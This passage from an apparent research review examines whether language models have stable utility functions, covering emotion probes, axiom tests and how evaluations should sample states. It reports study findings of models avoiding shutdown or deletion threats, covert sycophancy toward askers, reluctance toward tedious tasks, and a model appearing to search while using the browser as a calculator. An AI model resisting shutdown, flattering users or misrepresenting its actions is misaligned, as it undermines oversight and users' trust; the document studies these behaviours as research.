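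The models may also be judging the text itself. Writing good news scored +1.09 and writing bad news −0.12, although the work is much the same. A reader asked which conversation was more cheerful would rank them in the same order, so the scores could differ even if the writing didn't put the model in any particular state.

### Objections to the measurement

*Do bots feel bad?* accepts that the experiments by Ren, Sofroniew, Han and their colleagues found internal states with some basic features of valence. The states are positive or negative, vary in degree, and respond predictably to what the model reads. But preferences and beliefs could have the same features. A person can believe that a conversation was unpleasant for somebody else without feeling bad, and a model could likewise rank conversations by how unpleasant they are for others without being in an unpleasant state itself.

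Valence is distinguished mainly by its effect on motivation. An agent seeks more of a pleasant state and less of an unpleasant one. Ren and colleagues tested the negative side by giving models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with lower experienced utility, but the strength of this relationship varied widely. *Do bots feel bad?* points out that a model trained to recognise inappropriate requests might both end such conversations and call them unhappy, without a common state causing both. Nobody steered the models along the probe's direction to see whether they would then end an otherwise harmless conversation.

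Ending a conversation changes the model's situation as well as its internal state. A painkiller, by contrast, removes a headache and leaves everything else as it was. None of the three studies gave models an option like the painkiller, but Berg and Kaiser did. They told OLMo-2-32B that an unspecified "adjustment" would affect its responses and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to remove it. The adjustment steered the model towards a pleasant or an unpleasant state.

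The model removed strongly negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. In one conversation, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and removed the steering in the same turn. It showed no clear tendency to seek pleasant states. With strong positive steering, it applied the adjustment in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when no steering was imposed, a difference that chance could explain.

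This is the closest result so far to a model taking a painkiller, but it comes from one model and has another possible explanation. OLMo could read the gloomy text it had written under negative steering, and it may have removed the steering to improve its answers. Testing steering that lowers the quality of the text without making it gloomy would help separate the two explanations.

Another objection is that the measurements may describe a character the model is playing rather than the model itself. Ren and colleagues' question presupposes that the model can be happy, which may lead it to answer as a character who can. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same emotion vectors active when Claude expressed sadness in its normal voice and when a user asked it to play someone sad. *Do bots feel bad?* treats this as some evidence that the unprompted sadness is no more genuine than the acted kind.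 Other philosophers reply that if a model has mental states at all, they belong to the character it produces, so playing a character doesn't rule out having that character's states.

The dispute matters in practice even if no model feels anything. If Claude's functional emotions belong to the assistant character, a persona prompt could change which situations trigger them and what they make the model do. If they belong to the model as a whole, they should persist when the character changes. Settling the dispute would not show whether any of these states is conscious. Berg and Kaiser make the same point about their own results, since a model could avoid an unpleasant state just as an animal does without this showing whether it experiences anything.

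## Whether shifting preferences are compatible with a utility function

Whether a utility function can still describe a model's shifting choices depends on how much of the function we allow to change from one state to another. This is true whether or not anything like a mood lies behind the shifts.

### Three hypotheses

Let g_s(x, y) be the log-odds with which a model chooses x over y in state s, after averaging over both orders of presentation. If the model answers directly at temperature 1, this is the logit gap between the two answers. There are three possibilities:

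- Fixed utility: g_s(x, y) = k_s × (u(x) − u(y)), with k_s > 0. One function u holds in every state, and the state changes only k_s, which measures how decisively the model acts on it.
- State-conditioned utility: g_s(x, y) = u(x, s) − u(y, s). Each state has its own utility function.
- No utility: in at least some states, no function u(x, s) predicts even which of two outcomes the model usually chooses.

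Fitting a single Thurstonian model to all contexts, as Mazeika and colleagues did, assumes that each outcome has a fixed utility and its own noise level.

Suppose the utility gap between a and b is 1 in a neutral state and the gap between c and d is 2, so the model chooses a over b 73% of the time and c over d 88% of the time. Under fixed utility, a frightening story could halve k_s and lower these figures to 62% and 73%. It could not push either below 50%, because a positive k_s can't change the sign of a gap. Under state-conditioned utility, the story could change the first gap to −1, so the model would choose b over a 73% of the time.

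Within one state, fixed and state-conditioned utility make the same prediction. The utility of b cancels when we add two gaps, so

g_s(a, b) + g_s(b, c) = g_s(a, c).

If both gaps on the left are positive, so is the one on the right, and the model's majority choices can't form a cycle. Single answers still can, because they sometimes differ from the majority choice. With gaps of 1, 1 and 2, asking each of the three questions once produces a cycle about 13% of the time, and the cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. A few cycles in single answers are therefore not evidence against a utility function, but a persistent cycle in the majority choices would be.

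Repeating the same question can't distinguish between the hypotheses. A model might choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 99% of the time. It would answer each question consistently but still have no utility function.

| Hypothesis | Same question repeated | Majority choices within a state | Majority choices across states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility | Stable frequencies | No cycles | No reversals |
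| State-conditioned utility | Stable frequencies | No cycles | Reversals possible |
| No utility | Stable frequencies | Cycles in some states | Reversals possible |

The hypothesis that a model has one strictly fixed utility function already looks false. Rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 across Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks, so a single function is a fair approximation when outcomes are far apart in value. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked a human life above restraints on an AI system in one task and below them in another, and exchange rates varied by a median factor of 2.47. Choosing between the other two hypotheses requires tests within a single state.

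### Axiom tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster ran six such tests on the twelve models in their portfolio experiment. Every test uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model fully satisfies the axiom.

| Test | Requirement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
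| Continuity | It passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually overtakes another | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If it favours a over b and b over c, it favours a over c | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It has no favourite between two copies of one portfolio | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves the odds between those two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

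A model that chose at random would score about 0.5 on transitivity, so even the lowest score, Claude 4.5 Haiku's, is far from random. Some of that model's cycles may be sampling errors, because Buchanan and Foster couldn't read its logits and relied on 25 answers per question. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing one option, the majority of 25 answers will favor the other about 15% of the time. Among the seven open-weight models, whose logits they could read, the lowest score was 0.957.

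The transitivity test was fairly easy, however. In a third of its comparisons, one portfolio was better on both return and risk, and every open-weight model always chose that portfolio. These comparisons make cycles less likely whatever the model's attitude to risk.

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they nearly always picked the same letter when both portfolios were identical. This bias doesn't affect the outcome when the portfolios are identical, but it also influences other choices. The seven open-weight models picked the same position whichever order the portfolios were shown in for 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and for 42% of comparisons between portfolios designed to have equal utility. They never did so when one portfolio was clearly better. We would expect this pattern from a utility function plus a small bonus for one position,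 because the bonus decides the choice only when the utilities are close.

The failures of independence look more serious, but the index exaggerates them for models with strong preferences. It equals 2/(1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. Suppose a third option shrinks all log-odds by a fifth. A model whose log-odds fall from 10 to 8 scores 0.24, even though it still makes the same choice more than 99.9% of the time, whereas a model whose log-odds fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores 0.95.

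Buchanan and Foster's data fit this explanation. The open-weight models' ranking by how strongly their logits respond to utility is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on independence. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk attitude at three different logit scales, its independence score was 0.95 at the smallest scale and 0.50 at the largest. They conclude that the order of the models' preferences is relatively stable but the intensity isn't. The order therefore comes close to following a utility function, although the intensities don't follow one exactly.

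Rewording the question produced the pattern that state-conditioned utility predicts. Across three wordings, the open-weight models always favoured the clearly better portfolio, and transitivity never fell below about 0.89. Yet the fitted risk aversion β of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091 in the original wording, 0.0058 in a paraphrase and 0.0002 in a compact table, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For a choice between a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 40%, the fitted values imply that Llama chooses the riskier portfolio 43% of the time in the original wording and 53% in the table. So when a model is indecisive, a large change in its fitted risk aversion can mean only a small change in its behaviour.

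All these questions used neutral prompts, so they don't show whether a model is as coherent after reading a frightening story or when given a persona. The best direct evidence on emotion comes from Tak and colleagues, who found a modest fall in axiom compliance. This suggests that the model still has a utility function, but a somewhat noisier one.

### A game with threats

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reports a more pessimistic result. The researchers told eight models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, where each number earned that many points. Choosing 3 also came with one of five threats to the model: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth category had no threat but offered free time for choosing 2. The researchers varied the strength of the threat or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each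 question 50 times at each level.

A model that cares about both points and its own survival should choose 3 when the threat is mild and switch when it becomes severe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this for deletion, switching between levels 4 and 5. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided 3 as soon as there was any threat of deletion but ignored the other threats.

Mikaelson and colleagues sorted the 48 combinations of model and category by the size, statistical significance and shape of the response:

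| Class | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large and gradual trade-off | 1 | 2.1% |
| Trade-off with a threshold, or a smaller gradual one | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak trade-off | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

They count the top two classes, 10.4% of the total, as meaningfully coherent. They conclude that current models lack unified preference structures.

The 54.2% with no trade-off are weak evidence for that conclusion. In most of these cases, the model's choices hardly changed with the level of the threat. A model that chooses 3 however severe the threat has coherent preferences. It values points and is either indifferent to the threat or cares much less about it. The prompt also told it to maximise points. Such a result is evidence against a desire to survive, which the researchers were partly testing for, but it isn't evidence against a utility function.

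The "weak" class also includes some strong responses. GPT-4o went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as the threat of deletion grew, but the researchers classed this as weak because the decline was uneven. The top classes required the share of answers choosing 3 to change in one direction at every step. With 50 answers per level, even if the true probability fell evenly from 95% to 5%, the observed share would rise by chance at one or more steps in over two thirds of experiments. A coherent but noisy model would therefore usually miss the top classes.

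In 23 of the 48 combinations, there was a statistically significant response to the level of the threat or reward. The models differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o responded in all six categories, while Gemini 1.5 Pro responded in none.

Mikaelson and colleagues also considered the purely strategic explanation that a model avoids shutdown only to earn points in later rounds. They tested this by adding a sentence to tell the model that this was the final round. The changes in behaviour didn't fit this explanation, but the test used only ten answers per level.

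### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent can also choose badly by its own standards, for instance by failing to look ahead. If an analyst mistakes such errors for preferences, the agent's utility function will seem to change whenever a task becomes harder. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses this by estimating preferences and errors together.

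They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games with a scripted partner. The players could contribute to a public good, pay to prevent a shared loss, or harvest a resource that might run out. With X for the model's earnings, Y for the partner's and E for the effect on the environment, the utility function was proportional to

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + vE.

The parameter a is the partner's share of the weight on money. The parameters m, e and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment. The probability of an action is then

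P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/n.

P_full comes from planning over all the remaining rounds, and P_one from considering only the current round. The model considers only the current round with probability ω and picks at random among the n actions with probability ε. Other parameters allow for imprecise choices, discounting of the future and a tendency to repeat the last action. A low contribution to the public good could come from a low value of a or a high value of ω, so the fit uses many different situations to distinguish them.

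The researchers also estimated preferences from 15 sets of simple one-off choices, such as dividing money. With no persona, all three models weighted their own and the partner's payoffs about equally in these choices, but in the games the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

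This is further evidence against fixed utility, but the options differed between the tasks and the games, so the state was not the only thing that changed. The models' choices may also depend on something the formula leaves out, such as winning. Still, fitting the formula to one game helped predict choices in the others, so part of what it captured was stable.

Personas gave a similar result. Abels and colleagues used them to tell models what to care about, and the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92 depending on the setting. But a persona meant to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about a shared loss and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. Protecting the resource can also raise a player's earnings, so choices in that game may not show which motive produced them.

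### When a context makes a different outcome

A defender of the utility view can accept all these shifts. If the model chooses the gamble when calm and the cash when frightened, we can treat "cash when calm" and "cash when frightened" as separate outcomes with separate utilities, and the two choices no longer conflict. The function u(x, s) does no more than this. It seems reasonable, since a blanket is worth more on a cold night than on a warm one.

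But if utility can depend on the state s, any pattern of choices can be made to fit a utility function. If u(x, s) is 1 for whatever the model chooses in state s and 0 for everything else, the model always maximises utility. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for human choices in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument.

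In Broome's example, Maurice has cyclic preferences. He prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He is therefore ranking four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences over the four are transitive. But if people may always split outcomes in this way, no pattern of choice can violate the transitivity axiom.

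Broome limits which differences count. Two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can call them distinct but require a rational person to be indifferent between them unless they differ in this way. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the only alternative is the large one. The example passes Broome's test because taking the last large apple from a host is a different act from taking it when nobody else wants it.

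Broome's rule can sort the experiments on language models by whether the change in context justifies a different choice. Writing for a different audience can justify one, and so can a new description of the deal, as in Cook and colleagues' currency trade. But an unrelated story about a car crash doesn't change what $100 buys, so if the story changes how the model values $100, its preferences have shifted without a reason under Broome's rule. Swapping the letters A and B also gives no reason for a different choice.

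This answer requires a judgment about what is rational to care about, and followers of David Hume reject such judgments. On their view, any preference is acceptable if it is consistent with the agent's others. James Dreier proposed a test that relies only on the agent's own attitudes. Maurice's excuse is valid if his preferences in hypothetical choices between the finer outcomes show that he really cares about the difference. Mamou constructs cases in which a person seems reasonable but fails this test, or passes it for the wrong reason. Mamou replies that decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already contains everything the agent cares about. A separate theory is needed to determine which description is right.

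The hypothesis that utility depends on state is also testable if researchers ask enough questions in each state. With three outcomes, six of the eight possible patterns of strict pairwise choice are transitive, so a transitive result is weak evidence. With ten outcomes, only about one pattern in 9.7 million is transitive. Finding a utility function that fits all 45 choices after one frightening story is therefore informative, even if a different function fits after a calm story. The hypothesis becomes empty only if every question counts as a new state. Experimenters can prevent this by asking all the questions for a given state after exactly the same text.

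### A money pump

An agent can be coherent in every state and still lose money by trading as its state changes. The agent from earlier sections values a 50% chance of $100 at $50 when calm and at $25 when frightened. If it owns the gamble and reads a frightening story, it will sell the gamble to a trader for $30, because $30 is more than $25. Once it has calmed down, it will buy the gamble back for $45, because $45 is less than $50. It then owns the same gamble and has $15 less. Ten such cycles cost it $150, although each trade looked good when the agent made it.

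Philosophers call this a money pump and usually use it to argue against preferences that are faulty at a single time. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses money pumps to defend several axioms of expected utility theory, and finds compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. Those axioms don't cover changes of state, so the agent with two utility functions can satisfy all of them both when calm and when frightened, and the trader still makes $15 a cycle.

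The loss depends on the size of the shift. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B, the gamble's implied value fell only from about $48 to $42, so a trader could take at most $6 a cycle. An agent can also lose money through noise alone. If it always values the gamble at $40 but sometimes errs, it will eventually sell the gamble for $30 and later buy it back for $45. Frightening this agent first would not help the trader.

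One reply is that an agent with foresight would refuse the first trade. If the frightened agent knows that it will soon calm down and buy the gamble back for $45, it knows that selling for $30 will leave it with the same gamble and $15 less, which it disprefers in either mood. This reply works only if the agent expects both the change of mood and the second offer. If it thinks a second offer is unlikely, it will still want to sell for $30.

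A language model can have this foresight within one conversation, because its input includes the record of earlier trades. If the two trades happen in separate conversations with no shared memory, neither copy of the model can detect the cycle.

Another reply is that the agent can precommit. While calm, it could arrange that it can't sell the gamble for less than $50. If it foresees a full cycle, it should be willing to pay up to $15 for this protection. But when frightened, the agent thinks it overpays for risk when calm, and would like to stop itself from spending more than $25 on the gamble. Either commitment stops the money pump, so avoiding losses gives no reason to favor the calm preferences. We need some other reason to treat one state as the agent's true view and the other as a lapse.

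### Whether the model is serving the user

All three hypotheses assume that the state changes how the model values outcomes or how reliably it chooses. Perhaps it changes neither, and the model is trying to give users what they want. If w stands for the user's wishes, the model chooses the x with the highest value of

Σ_w p(w | s) v(x, w).

Here v is fixed and only p, the model's guess about the user, depends on the state. Suppose v rewards the model for matching the user's attitude to risk. If the model thinks there is a 30% chance that the user wants caution, it gambles. If a frightening story raises that estimate to 70%, the model takes the cash. An observer sees a reversal even though the model's utility function hasn't changed.

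Some evidence fits this account. Claude Mythos Preview chose benefits for models much more often when the prompt hinted that the questioner cared about them. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. Such a question scored 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise equal one, which means models would choose it over the other about 14% of the time. All 20 models showed this aversion, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. This suggests that a user's likely reaction affects what a model chooses, although someone who asks a hard question presumably wants an answer.

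Other preferences in the same study are hard to explain as attempts to please. The researchers let the models write freely, constructed questions that would elicit similar texts, and offered these alongside real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the constructed questions, which tended to invite abstract reflection, to every category of real ones. Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, although this reluctance doesn't help users who need a list sorted. The difference was larger in more capable models.

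A model's choices can also be explained by its guess about what the user wants, but this explanation is untestable if we infer the guess from the choice, because the guess will always fit. To avoid this, a researcher could follow Yamin and colleagues and measure the belief separately, by asking the model in each state which option the user would prefer and checking whether its predictions change with its choices. The researcher could also have the user state a wish explicitly. If the model's choices still changed after a frightening story, a changed guess about the user would be an unlikely cause.

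### Whose utility function it is

The money pump shows irrationality only if the same agent makes both trades. Suppose a frightened person sells the gamble to a trader for $30 and a different, calmer person buys it for $45. The trader earns $15, and nobody has been inconsistent. Whether a language model's shifting choices are irrational therefore depends on what we count as the agent.

The weights are one candidate, since they are the same in both trades. They determine the logits after every possible text, so in a sense they have a single utility function with two arguments. They can also store an attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and measured 0.0046 on questions it hadn't seen in training. They didn't report whether the trained attitude survives a persona prompt or an emotional story. If a function covers a model's imitations of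 both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, we can't use it to predict a choice until we specify the state.

A conversation is a more natural unit for questions about foresight, because everything in it shares one record. But preferences can change within a conversation, as they did in Geng and colleagues' debates, so a model may have more than one utility function in the same conversation.

The third candidate is the persona. Gilg and colleagues point out that the preferences a model displays may belong to the character it adopts rather than to the model. On this view, a trader who profits from a disagreement between the Assistant and the evil Damien Kross exposes no inconsistency, but one who profits by frightening the Assistant does. This matches how we judge people better than the other two candidates do. Its weakness is that characters have no sharp boundaries. A vlog script partly replaces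 the Assistant, and long conversations can gradually draw a model away from it.

The owner of the money loses $15 a cycle on any of these views. A company that runs the same weights in thousands of conversations could lose it even if no conversation changed state, because a trader could buy the gamble from frightened copies and sell it to calm ones. The company could protect itself with a rule in its trading software that no copy may sell a gamble for less than the company last paid for it. After paying $45, it would refuse an offer of $30, whatever state the model was in.

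## How an evaluation should sample states

The trading company can protect itself without knowing how its model behaves when frightened, but most evaluators need to know how a model chooses in states that nobody has tested. They may be deciding, for example, whether to let a model manage savings or whether to believe that it wants to keep running.

### The claim and the states it covers

The claim "this model avoids risk" can refer to the states in the test or to all the states in which people will use the model. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the US standards agency's 2026 guidance on benchmark statistics, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about the wider population need larger error bars because the result also depends on which questions ended up in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ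 reliably on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Likewise, a clear difference between two models after five particular stories is weak evidence of how they compare after other stories.

The evaluator also has to decide what to estimate. Suppose a model that manages savings can be in any of ten equally common states. In nine of them, it buys a volatile stock without asking the customer in 1% of runs, and in the tenth it does so in 40%.

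| What the evaluator wants to know | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Average over states, weighted by real use | 4.9% |
| Variation between states (standard deviation) | 11.7 percentage points |
| Rate in the worst state | 40% |

An evaluator who tests only a neutral prompt will probably report a rate of 1%, since that prompt probably puts the model in one of the nine ordinary states. A second model that buys the stock in 4.9% of runs in every state has the same average as the first but needs different precautions. The company could keep the first model out of the tenth state, but avoiding particular states would not lower the second model's rate.

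The average also depends on how common each state is. If the bad state made up 2% of real use instead of 10%, the average would be 1.8%, and at 20% it would be 8.8%. The rate in the bad state would be 40% either way. An evaluator who doesn't know how common each state is can still report the rate in each one and let readers apply their own weights.

### Drawing states from real conversations

When researchers think up a list of states, such as fear, anger and a vlog script, they have no natural way to weight them. Developers can weight states by how often they occur in records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses such records to predict rates of misbehaviour. The researchers sample conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new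 model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies. After the release, the researchers compare the predicted rates with the actual ones.

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, where the actual rate was 21 times higher than predicted.

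The large errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than from the use of old conversations. When Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations in the same simulated environment, the rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that last year's conversations represent next year's fairly well, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to sample states. But the researchers left out business customers, developers who use the API, and conversations with attached files, so the sample would miss states that occur mainly in those settings.

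Researchers outside the company can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Predictions from about 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so WildChat is a poor source of the states that develop over a long conversation.

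These studies measured misbehaviour. Preferences are harder to measure this way because few conversations contain a choice between two gambles. An evaluator could look for conversations that already call for such a choice, such as when a user asks where to put their savings. They could also add a choice to the end of a real conversation, but an abrupt question about lotteries after a chat about a divorce would itself put the model in an unusual state.

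### How many states, and how many runs in each

If a tenth of all states are bad, the chance that n random draws miss them all is 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29, so an evaluator needs 29 random states for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. For rare states, the number needed is about three divided by their share of the population. The same rule gives Sheahan and Carroll's detection limit of 0.003%, the rate at which a misbehaviour had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in their 100,000 conversations.

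The evaluator must also run the model enough times in each state to recognise a bad one. A single run in the bad state has only a 40% chance of producing the risky purchase. With ten runs, the bad state produces at least two risky purchases 95% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary state. A design with 29 states and ten runs in each would therefore usually find a bad state and rarely raise a false alarm. Behaviour that is rare even in the worst state is much harder to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that safety tests often take just one output per prompt, and argues that even hundreds may be too few.

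For the average, spreading the runs over many states is more efficient than repeating them in a few. In survey statistics, taking m runs in each state multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

compared with taking every run in a different state. Here ρ is the share of the variance in single runs that comes from differences between states, which is 0.29 in the example. The table shows three ways to use 1,000 runs when a tenth of a large population of states is bad.

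| Design | Standard error of the average | Chance of including a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 100 runs each | 3.7 points | 65% |
| 100 states, 10 runs each | 1.3 points | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 states, 1 run each | 0.7 points | Over 99.9% |

Treating all 1,000 runs in the first design as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, about a fifth of the true value. The design with 100 states is a good compromise, because ten runs per state are enough to identify most of the bad states.

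Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same effect in real evaluation data. Across random selections of 100 mathematics problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten variants of each of ten templates. States act like templates in this respect, since a hundred choices made after the same frightening story are all affected by whatever is peculiar to that story.

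A sample of very few states is too small to show how imprecise its estimate is. Qiu calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the sources in each test. With ten templates, these intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. In a test of coding tasks that all came from one software project, they never contained it, because there was only one source to resample. Qiu proposes estimating the variation between sources from a pilot study or from earlier models' results, then widening the interval to account for it.

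Repeating the same questions can still be useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. In comparisons between pairs of models on one mathematics benchmark, noise from the choice of questions was much smaller than the total noise, so averaging over repeated answers improved precision considerably. An evaluator can also compare two states more precisely by using the same outcomes in both and pairing the results.

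### Searching for the worst state

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a state that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations. A test with 1,000 random states has only a 1% chance of including it, yet the state will come up about ten times in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the general point that a deployed model's worst case gets worse as people use the model more.

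An adaptive search samples some inputs, notes which ones the model gets wrong, samples similar inputs more often, and repeats. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used one on arithmetic word problems with changeable names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few inputs. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which a certain fraction was 2/7. In the best case, the adaptive search cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. An evaluator could similarly vary the emotion, intensity, length and narrator of a story and use the algorithm to find the worst combination.

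Averaging the runs from such a search greatly overstates the overall rate. If half the runs in the savings example come from bad states, the raw average is 20.5%, although the true average is 4.9%. Kim and colleagues correct for this by weighting each run:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ).

N is the number of runs and zᵢ is the state in run i. The term f(zᵢ) is 1 if the risky act occurred and 0 if it didn't, P is the state's probability in real use, and Q is its probability in the search. In the example, runs in bad states have a weight P/Q of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and runs in ordinary states have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8, which is 4.9% again.

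The correction requires the evaluator to know both P and Q, and the search must have some chance of reaching every state in which the act can occur. A person who tries frightening stories until one works has no known Q. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this kind of search shows where and how a model fails but not how often. Even a well-calculated probability applies only to the distribution of prompts it assumes. When Eshra and colleagues changed that distribution, their estimates for the same behaviour changed substantially.

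Searching for the worst state also exaggerates how bad it is. Suppose that 29 states all have a true rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests each one 20 times. The highest observed rate will be 25% or more in about 72% of experiments, because the evaluator picked the highest of 29 noisy numbers. Testing the apparent worst state again with fresh runs removes this error. The search may still have missed a worse state, so the result is a lower bound on the worst case.

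### Generalisability theory

After choosing the states, the evaluator should test every model on every outcome in every state, using every instrument (a prompt format together with its scoring rule). If one model were given the frightening stories and another the calm ones, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a difference in their results came from the models or from the stories.

In the 1970s, Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalisability theory, a method for analysing such designs. It treats each score as the sum of the property the evaluator wants to measure and several sources of error, and estimates how much variance each adds. Facets are the conditions that could have been different, such as the instrument.

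Take a model's profile over a set of outcomes, meaning how much more or less it likes each outcome than models in general do. If only the instrument varies, the generalisability coefficient is

G = σ²(mo) / [ σ²(mo) + σ²(mio)/nᵢ + σ²(e)/(nᵢ nᵣ) ].

σ²(mo) is the variance of the part of the profile that is the same under every instrument, σ²(mio) is the variance of the part that changes with the instrument, and σ²(e) is the variance between repeated runs. The design uses nᵢ instruments and nᵣ repeats with each. G is the share of the variance in the measured profiles that would survive a new choice of instruments. A G of 1 means that all of it would, and a G of 0 means that none would.

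More repeats reduce only the last term. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with artificial data in which language models grade short written requests by learners of English. Repeated grades from the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.93, but G for a single grade was only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable.

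G suits claims about order, such as which of two models dislikes shutdown more. For claims about level, such as whether a model gambles in fewer than 5% of runs, Kishore recommends a stricter coefficient that also counts disturbances that raise or lower all scores together.

### One profile through five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this method to preferences that matter for the welfare of AI systems. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. Each question came in five formats:

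- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which of two outcomes the model is about to choose
- a task in which the model collects points, and one option carries a cost that grows in numbered steps
- the same kind of task, with the size of the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth one unit of another

Five repeats of every combination produced 11,400 scored answers. The main analysis covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and the related Hermes 3 returned too few usable scores to be included. Because the formats use different units, Hung rescaled the scores to a common mean and spread within each combination of model and instrument.

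| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (shared by all models and instruments) | 0.188 | 17.9% |
| Instrument and outcome | 0.312 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.196 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 0.328 | 31.1% |

Two of these rows measure differences between models. Differences that stay the same under every instrument account for 0.028, and differences that change with the instrument account for 0.196, or 87.6% of their sum. Noise would make some differences appear to depend on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one profile for all instruments. The highest share in any simulation was 44%, so noise alone can't explain the result. Removing any one model or instrument from the real data left the share between 78% and 93%.

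The coefficient G was 0.348. To see how many instruments would raise it to 0.80, we can rearrange the formula:

G/(1 − G) = nᵢ × σ²(mo) / [ σ²(mio) + σ²(e)/nᵣ ].

With the number of repeats fixed, the ratio G/(1 − G) is proportional to the number of instruments. With five instruments, G is 0.348, so the ratio is 0.348/0.652, or about 0.53. Raising G to 0.80 requires a ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, which is about 7.5 times as large. That takes 7.5 × 5 = 37.5 instruments, rounded up to 38. More repeats would help little. Doubling the repeats to ten raises G to 0.378, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to about 0.42.

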